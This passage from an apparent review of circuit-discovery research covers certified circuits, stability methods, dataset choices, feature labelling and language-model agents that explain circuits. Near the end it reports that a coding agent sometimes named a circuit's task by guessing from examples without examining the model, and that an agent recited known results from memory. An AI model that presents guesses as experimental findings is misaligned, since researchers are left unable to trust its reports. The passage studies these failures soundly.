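Deleting more examples gives a larger radius but leaves fewer examples for each run. With τ = 0.95, raising the deletion probability p from 0.95 to 0.99 increases the radius r from 11 to 59. With only 50 photographs, ResNet-101's circuits became clearly worse at these radii. But with 1,000 photographs, about ten remain per run at p = 0.99, and the circuits with a radius of 59 did better than those from the ordinary search on all five image test sets.

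The large radii for text are less convincing. Anani and colleagues used 100 prompts per task. For IOI they set p to 0.95, which leaves about five prompts per run and gives a radius of 8 or 9. For the other two tasks they set p to 0.99, which leaves an average of one prompt per run and none in 37% of runs, and they report radii of 42 to 59. An edge could therefore pass a threshold of 85% on these two tasks only if the search also chose it when given no prompts. If the program redraws empty sets, the formula no longer applies, and replacing 59 of the 100 prompts could affect about 70% of the votes.

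### Results on images and text

The ordinary search for ResNet-101 scores neurons by their relevance to the class and keeps the highest-scoring share in each layer. For GPT-2 Small, the ordinary search is EAP-IG. The table gives each circuit's accuracy when it runs alone, at the size where accuracy peaks. Size is the share of neurons or edges kept.

| Test set | Full model | Ordinary circuit: accuracy | Certified circuit: accuracy | Ordinary: size | Certified: size |
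|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% | 95% | 70.0% | 33.6% |
| ImageNet-A (photographs that fool classifiers) | 7% | 60% | 94% | 40.0% | 34.2% |
| OOD-CV (unusual settings, poses and weather) | 20% | 73% | 93% | 40.0% | 26.9% |
| ImageNet-C (blurred) | 57% | 72% | 92% | 70.0% | 41.6% |
| ImageNet-O (objects outside ImageNet's classes) | 81% | 93% | 98% | 70.0% | 41.7% |
| IOI | 100% | 100% | 100% | 30.0% | 12.9% |
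| IOI-Hard (longer prompts) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 20.0% | 12.5% |
| Greater-Than | 100% | 100% | 100% | 4.0% | 1.0% |
| IOI, with distractions | 98% | 99% | 100% | 80.0% | 48.7% |
| IOI-Hard, with distractions | 79% | 85% | 91% | 30.0% | 29.7% |
| Greater-Than, with distractions | 100% | 100% | 100% | 4.0% | 0.8% |

On ImageNet, the certified circuits are 12 points more accurate than the ordinary ones, with about half as many neurons. Averaging over many runs and using a strict threshold both contribute to this improvement. When Anani and colleagues kept every neuron that more than half of the runs had chosen, the circuits were better than the ordinary ones but clearly worse than the certified ones. For the class "digital watch", the neurons on which the procedure abstained mostly responded to things that appear alongside watches, such as hands and wrists.

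The image accuracies do not show that the circuits reproduce the model, however. The full model classifies 78% of the ImageNet pictures correctly, and only 7% of those in ImageNet-A, where the certified circuits score 94%. As with Vi-CD, each circuit is tested only on pictures assigned to its own class, so favouring that class is enough to score well. The ImageNet-O result points in this direction. None of its pictures shows an ImageNet class, so the "right" answer is presumably the class that classifiers mistake the object for. A score of 98% then means that the circuits almost always give their own class as the answer when it is absent. (The figures for ordinary ImageNet also come from the same photographs that the search used.)

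The large gain also depends on the scoring method and the model. When neurons were ranked by activation instead of relevance, certification raised ImageNet accuracy only from 80% to 82%. On ViT-B/16, the peak accuracies of certified and ordinary circuits differed by at most about two percentage points on all five test sets.

The text results are better evidence that certification removes unnecessary parts, because they come from new prompts with varying answers. Certified circuits kept perfect accuracy with 58% fewer edges on IOI, 38% fewer on IOI-Hard and 75% fewer on Greater-Than. Some of this reduction may come from choosing among more settings. Anani and colleagues tried nine combinations of τ and p and reported the best one for each test set, whereas the ordinary search varied only in size.

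### Why extra neurons hurt image circuits

Image circuits lose accuracy as they grow past their best size, while the accuracy of text circuits mostly levels off. Anani and colleagues attribute the loss to competing or spurious features that enter larger circuits. This is plausible because an image circuit is tested on a single class, so neurons that support other labels can only hurt its accuracy, whereas a text circuit has to give different answers to different prompts.

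Another, simpler reason is that a circuit that includes everything is the full model, so its accuracy must end up at the full model's level. On ImageNet this is 78%, so a circuit that peaks at 95% has to lose 17 points as it grows. On the ordinary text prompts the full model scores 100%, so accuracy doesn't have to fall. The IOI-Hard prompts, which contain distractions, fit this explanation because the certified circuit peaks at 91% and the full model gets only 79%. The curves therefore probably differ more because of the tasks and how researchers score them than because of images and text as such.

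### The cost of a thousand searches

Finding a certified circuit for one ResNet-101 class took 2.42 seconds, about 2.4 times as long as an ordinary search. The program scores each photograph once and stores the result, so each of the 1,000 runs only combines the stored scores of the photographs remaining in that run. Without this shortcut, the search took about 17 minutes.

The shortcut works for methods such as EAP-IG that average a separate score for each example. It would not work for ACDC, because each of ACDC's decisions depends on the edges it has already removed using the whole set. At 8 minutes per search, as in the IOI run described earlier, 1,000 ACDC searches would take more than five days on one GPU. But if every run agrees, 53 to 154 runs are enough for thresholds between 0.7 and 0.9.

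### Changes outside the guarantee

The guarantee covers only a few edits, so it does not apply when the prompts pose the task in a new way. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 Small. The circuits fell into two groups according to the prompts' templates, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them. Rewriting 100 prompts in a different template would take 100 edits, more than any of the radii above allow.

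Wu and colleagues also try to make the search less variable. Their method, CEAP, multiplies the change in an edge's value at each step along the path between the two inputs by the gradient at that step, then adds the results. EAP-IG instead multiplies the edge's total change by an average gradient. Suppose an edge's value rises from 0 to 2 in the first half of the path, where the gradient is 1, then stays at 2 in the second half, where the gradient is 0. EAP-IG gives 2 × 0.5 = 1, while CEAP gives the correct effect, 2 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 2. The circuits CEAP found from different samples of prompts overlapped with each other at least as much as EAP-IG's did. The two methods' circuits were about equally faithful, so any gain in stability did not come from choosing irrelevant edges.

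Certified Circuits also holds the search settings fixed. *CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) varies them, pruning one attribution graph with several combinations of thresholds and keeping only the edges that survive every time. The method adapts stability selection, a statistical technique from 2010 that repeats a selection on random subsets of the data. The circuits CIRCUS found were about 40 times smaller than all the pruned versions combined. Patching their nodes had 57% of the effect of patching the nodes from all the versions combined, compared with 20% for the same number of random nodes. CIRCUS gives no formal guarantee, because the chosen thresholds are not a random sample.

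### A stable circuit need not be faithful

The two kinds of guarantee answer different questions.

| | Verified faithfulness | Certified Circuits |
|---|---|---|
| What is fixed | The circuit and its reference images | The model, the search method and its settings |
| What may vary | Each pixel, by up to ε, or the values of removed parts | Up to r examples |
| What the proof covers | The circuit's output stays within δ of the model's | Most runs still make the same decision about each part kept or ruled out |
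| Certainty | Certain | 99.9% confidence |
| Models tested | Image networks with 8 to 72 parts | ResNet-50, ResNet-101, ViT-B/16 and GPT-2 Small |
| Cost per circuit | 3 to 90 minutes | 2.4 seconds on ResNet-101 with stored scores, 17 minutes without |

A search that doesn't use the examples would always pass the stability test. For example, choosing neurons by the size of their weights gives the same circuit every time, even though neurons chosen this way hardly mattered in Rajaram and colleagues' tests.

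Voting can also damage a faithful circuit. Suppose the model needs only one of two interchangeable signals, and the search keeps one or the other depending on the examples. Each signal gets about half of the votes, so the procedure abstains on both, and the final circuit has neither. Researchers still have to test whether the finished circuit is faithful.

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) provides a statistical guarantee for that kind of test. The method computes a 95% confidence interval for a circuit's average score over all prompts of a certain kind. Unlike an ordinary confidence interval, it stays valid even if researchers check the results repeatedly and stop as soon as they are satisfied. For IOI in GPT-2 Small, Asiaee restored a circuit's heads to their clean values in a corrupted run and measured how much of the logit difference returned. For circuits of 3 to 13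 heads, 102 to 118 samples were enough to establish an average recovery of at least 90%.

This takes few enough resources to become routine, but the score barely distinguished the circuits, with three heads recovering 96.4% and thirteen recovering 97.2%. Asiaee acknowledges that a score can be estimated reliably without measuring the right thing.

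## What people still have to do

People still have to choose the examples used to find a certified circuit, and the result is a list of parts without an explanation of what they do. The table shows who makes each decision in the main methods. In the table, a "default" is a standard setting that researchers can change.

| Method | Examples | Corrupted inputs | Level of detail | Thresholds | Interpretation |
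|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand analysis | Person | Person | Person | Person, case by case | Person, during the search |
| ACDC | Person | Person | Person | Person sets τ | Person |
| EAP-IG | Person | Person | Default: heads and MLPs | Person sets the circuit's size or a faithfulness target | Person |
| Edge Pruning | Person | Person | Default: heads and MLPs | Person sets the share of edges to remove | Person |
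| Cross-Layer Attribution | Person: pictures of a concept | None | Default: neurons, in layers a person picks | Person sets the neurons per layer | Person |
| Vi-CD | Person picks a class from a labelled dataset | Method: other networks cut out the object and fill the hole | Default: heads and MLPs, with a shared attention input | Person, for each class | Person |
| Attribution graphs | Person: one prompt | None | Method: a trained transcoder supplies the features | Default: share of influence to keep | Person groups and labels features |
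| Verified circuits | Person: a few reference images | Default (zeros) or method (values from nearby images) | Person: neurons or filters | Person sets ε and δ | Person |
| Certified Circuits | Person; the method deletes some at random | As in the search it wraps | As in the search it wraps | Person sets the deletion rate and voting threshold | Person |

Methods that remove one decision often add another. For example, an attribution graph needs only one prompt, but someone must first train the transcoder. Even MechRL, whose trained policy decides which edges to remove, needs a person to set up the task.

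### The choices behind one circuit

The table hides how many decisions a single entry can involve. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, used EAP-IG to study whether a model expects a sentence to continue with a person or a thing. "The bridge was inspected by the" calls for someone such as an engineer, while "The bridge was flooded by the" calls for something such as a storm. They searched for circuits in GPT-2 Small, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B, and made these choices themselves:

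1. **Template.** Every sentence has the form "The [noun] was [verb] by the".
2. **Words.** They asked GPT-5.4 for ten themed lists of nouns and verbs, checked every list by hand, and combined the words into 20,000 sentence pairs.
3. **Plausibility.** Another language model judged whether each sentence made sense. They kept pairs in which both sentences scored above 0.90, and read 200 pairs themselves.
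4. **Answers.** They wrote rules for drawing about 500 nouns for people and 500 for things from WordNet, a database of English words. Animals are in neither set.
5. **Tokens.** They kept the 9,532 pairs whose nouns and verbs are single tokens in all four models.
6. **Measure.** They compared three measures and chose the average score of the person nouns minus that of the thing nouns.
7. **Successes.** They kept only pairs for which the model preferred the right kind of noun in both sentences, which was 45% to 50% of them. For the search they took 500 pairs with a margin above 0.5.
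8. **Search and graph.** They passed over a newer variant of EAP-IG because it is about five times slower, and merged all the edges between the same two components.
9. **Size.** They tried circuits from 30 edges upwards and took the smallest with a faithfulness of at least 85%.
10. **Checks.** They compared the circuits with random edges, repeated the search on three samples, removed the top edges, and tried three altered versions of the task.

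At least one of these choices clearly affected the result. When Punzo and colleagues replaced the answer nouns with names and searched again, the new circuits overlapped with the original ones of equal size by only 0.39 to 0.68 (IoU). When they changed both the sentences and the answers, the original circuits were right 5% to 52% of the time, compared with 84% to 94% for the full models. Because of the seventh choice, the circuits describe only how the models succeed, not what happens in the half of the pairs where they fail.

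### Automating the preparation

CircuitKIT, the toolkit by Seth and colleagues, automates some of this work. The user supplies a table of data and a sentence template, and the program fills in the template row by row. It can also make any missing corrupted sentences, for example by swapping a named person or place for another of the same type. It discards pairs of unequal length and grades the dataset green, yellow or red before the search, partly by checking whether the model can do the task. EAP-IG is the recommended search method.

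In a test on requests that a model should either refuse or answer, the program kept 265 of 334 pairs. Seth and colleagues warn that there may be nothing for its automatic corruptions to change in safety-related prompts, so users may have to write the corruptions themselves.

Results still depend heavily on the choice of search method. Seth and colleagues ran six methods on IOI in GPT-2 Small and compared each method's 15 highest-ranked components with 15 heads from the circuit found by hand. A variant of EAP-IG found 10 of those heads, EAP and EAP-IG found 9, and ACDC found 2, partly because the test forced ACDC's circuit to a fixed size. CD-T found none, although its circuit scored 0.89 and 1.00 on two faithfulness tests. Twelve of CD-T's 15 components were MLPs, which the original study by hand hardly examined, so the lack of overlap need not be a mistake.

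The circuits in these tests are also large. Seth and colleagues removed 30% of the components, which left 371 of 528 in Llama-3.2-1B. CircuitKIT can draw a circuit this large, but a person would struggle to explain it.

### Finding out what an attention head does

After the search, researchers have to work out what each part of the circuit does. For an attention head, they usually begin with its attention pattern, which shows how much the head attends to each earlier word. This is how Wang and colleagues noticed that the name movers attend to "Mary". The pattern does not show what the head passes on, so researchers also use the logit lens, which converts a model's internal state into scores for possible next words. They then test their hypothesis by patching in the head's output from a sentence that differs in one chosen respect, such as the order of the names.

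In the animacy study, the most important heads had almost the same attention patterns for both sentences in a pair, so the difference between the sentences probably lies in the information the heads carry rather than where they attend. The first MLP was among the most important components in every model, but it did little to favour people or things directly, while later MLPs did more. Punzo and colleagues infer that early components prepare information about the verb, which later ones turn into a preference. They call this account preliminary because they did not identify what the components represent.

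Published labels can be wrong too. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, checked an attention head in Pythia-160M that earlier researchers had labelled a "previous-token head". On 150 ordinary texts, its strongest attention was on the previous token only 42% of the time.

### Finding out what an image neuron does

To interpret a neuron in an image model, researchers look at the pictures that activate it most, or at synthetic pictures made by feature visualisation. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) measured how much this helps. They showed people nine pictures that strongly activated a neuron and nine that hardly did, then asked which of two new pictures would activate it more. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers about 767 neurons and similar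 units in nine models.

People shown real photographs as examples were right about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Feature visualisations helped less in every model tested with them. None of the newer models was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, the network with the car circuit. The 80% is a best case because the two new pictures came from the extremes of the neuron's range. Accuracy fell sharply when the researchers chose less extreme pictures.

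To understand a circuit, people also have to make a harder judgement about what causes a neuron to respond. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, 2021), people predicted how covering part of a picture would change a neuron's activation. They were right 68% of the time with feature visualisations and 60% with no help, and simpler kinds of example pictures worked about as well as feature visualisations. A possible reason, given in *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), is that for neurons in InceptionV1's last layer, synthetic pictures take a very different path through most of the network than photographs do.

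The evidence doesn't show that pictures are easier to interpret than text, even though a viewer can take in dozens at a glance. The most comparable figure for text comes from *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026). A language model read a description of a group of features and picked out the texts that activated them with 81.8% accuracy, where chance is again 50%. This is close to the figure for photographs, but a program made the judgments, and people had already selected the groups as meaningful. A photograph also contains many things at once, so the viewer must guess which one activated the feature, whereas in text researchers can highlight the word on which a feature is active. The study that traced circuits in Gemma-3-4B found visual features especially laborious to interpret.

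### Grouping and labelling features

To make an attribution graph readable, people group features with similar roles into supernodes and name them. They judge each feature's role by the texts that activate it and the next words it promotes. For example, several features that respond to Texas might become one node labelled "Texas". Patel and colleagues estimate that one graph takes one to two hours.

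They used GPT-5 mini, a small language model from OpenAI, for this job. It describes each feature based on five texts, groups the 50 most influential features, assigns the rest in batches, and then merges or drops groups. This costs about 5 cents for a small graph and 60 cents for a large one. It found a group for the intermediate step in 97 of 100 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", where the intermediate step is Texas. In two of the other three, it missed features that were in the graph. Doubling the activity of these groups made the right answer more likely, and switching them off made it less likely.

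On 15 graphs that people had annotated, the automatic groups matched or beat the human ones. In one test, a language model had to pick the feature that belonged to a group from ten descriptions. It chose correctly 66.6% of the time for human groups and 80.8% or more for automatic ones. This test favours the program because the program formed its groups from such descriptions. When the model had to recognise activating texts instead, the two kinds of group scored about the same. On arithmetic, the program's labels were too coarse to reveal the known structure, probably because the program doesn't use each feature's layer, position or connections.

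*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses some of that missing information by grouping neurons according to which input words activate them and which answers they promote. A language model then describes each group, and a second model uses the description to predict the group's behaviour. The description's score is the correlation between predicted and measured behaviour. For eight groups in the capitals task, human and automatic descriptions scored about equally well on inputs (0.78 and 0.77), and the automatic ones scored higher on outputs (0.81 against 0.65). The automatic descriptions had an advantage because ADAG generates several and keeps the one with the highest score. A person still sets the number of groups.

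*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2025) uses fixed rules to group features by how they respond to a few short prompts about the same concepts. A feature that always peaks on "Texas" counts as a detector for that word, while one that peaks on "is" or "the" just before "capital" counts as promoting "capital". To test the groups, Birardi and Paulo turned down those for one state, turned up those for Texas, and checked whether the model answered "Austin". This worked for 40 of 49 states, compared with 38 using human-made groups for Texas and none using random features.

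The swaps worked for 77.8% of pairs of book characters and 72.8% of pairs of states, but only 41.7% of pairs of products and 18.9% of pairs of paintings. Birardi and Paulo counted a swap as successful if any of several combinations of groups and strengths worked. This criterion is generous, but random features never exceeded 7.6% under a similar one. The researchers had tuned the rules' thresholds by hand and did not test how much the results depend on those thresholds.

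### Agents that run experiments

Labelling a feature from examples requires no experiment. An agent is a language model that can propose a hypothesis, write code to test it and revise the hypothesis. Haklay and colleagues gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 the parts of six published circuits and compared its explanations with the experts'. It often agreed with them, but so did the same model when it received a fixed set of results and could not run experiments.

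They then asked Claude about the IOI circuit without giving it any data, and it listed the heads by number and their roles. Agreement with a famous paper is therefore weak evidence that an agent can do research. Memory did not explain all of the agreement, though, because accuracy dropped when they replaced most of the experimental results with noise.

Haklay and colleagues also tried a test that needs no expert labels, based on the idea that swapping the weights of two heads that do the same job should change little. On a scale from −1 to 1, where higher means better-separated groups, the experts' groups scored 0.02 to 0.21, the agent's averaged −0.13 to 0.07, and random groups averaged −0.28 to −0.18. The agent's groups scored better than the random ones, but even the experts' groups were not sharply distinct.

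*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of memory by using 84 of InterpBench's trained circuits and leaving out IOI. Its agent, HyVE, examines a component, proposes a role for it, tests the proposal by intervening on the network, and tries again if the test fails, up to three times. It then assigns the component one of five types of role and infers what the whole circuit does.

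The table gives the results with four language models. Descriptions score 1 if correct and 0.5 if partly correct. The last column gives scores from a separate test on ten components of a circuit that adds three numbers in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary trained model.

| Model running HyVE | Role type right | Average description score | Task identified | Code that ran | Llama components explained correctly |
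|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% | 8 of 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% | 1 of 10 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% | Not run |

Always guessing the most common type would be right 44% of the time, so the first column overstates how well the agent does. The description scores better indicate how much a researcher could rely on the agent, and the highest is 0.59.

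The three stronger models usually based their hypotheses on what they had observed, but they failed more often when testing those hypotheses. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but nearly half of its code crashed. Claude's code usually ran, but its tests often left part of the hypothesis unchecked. Newer models may well make fewer coding errors, but a test can run without errors and still be badly designed.

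Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, without HyVE's fixed steps. It identified the task as often as HyVE did, but intervened on the network in only 15 cases. In four cases, it guessed the task from the examples without loading the model. So an agent can name the right task without any evidence about how the network performs it.

That evidence matters in the Llama circuit because some of its components carry signals that match the answer but have little effect on it. Gemini, which had the best description score on the small networks, often treated these signals as causes and got seven of the ten components wrong. Khan and colleagues recommend using such agents as assistants and leaving failed and incomplete experiments visible for a person to review.
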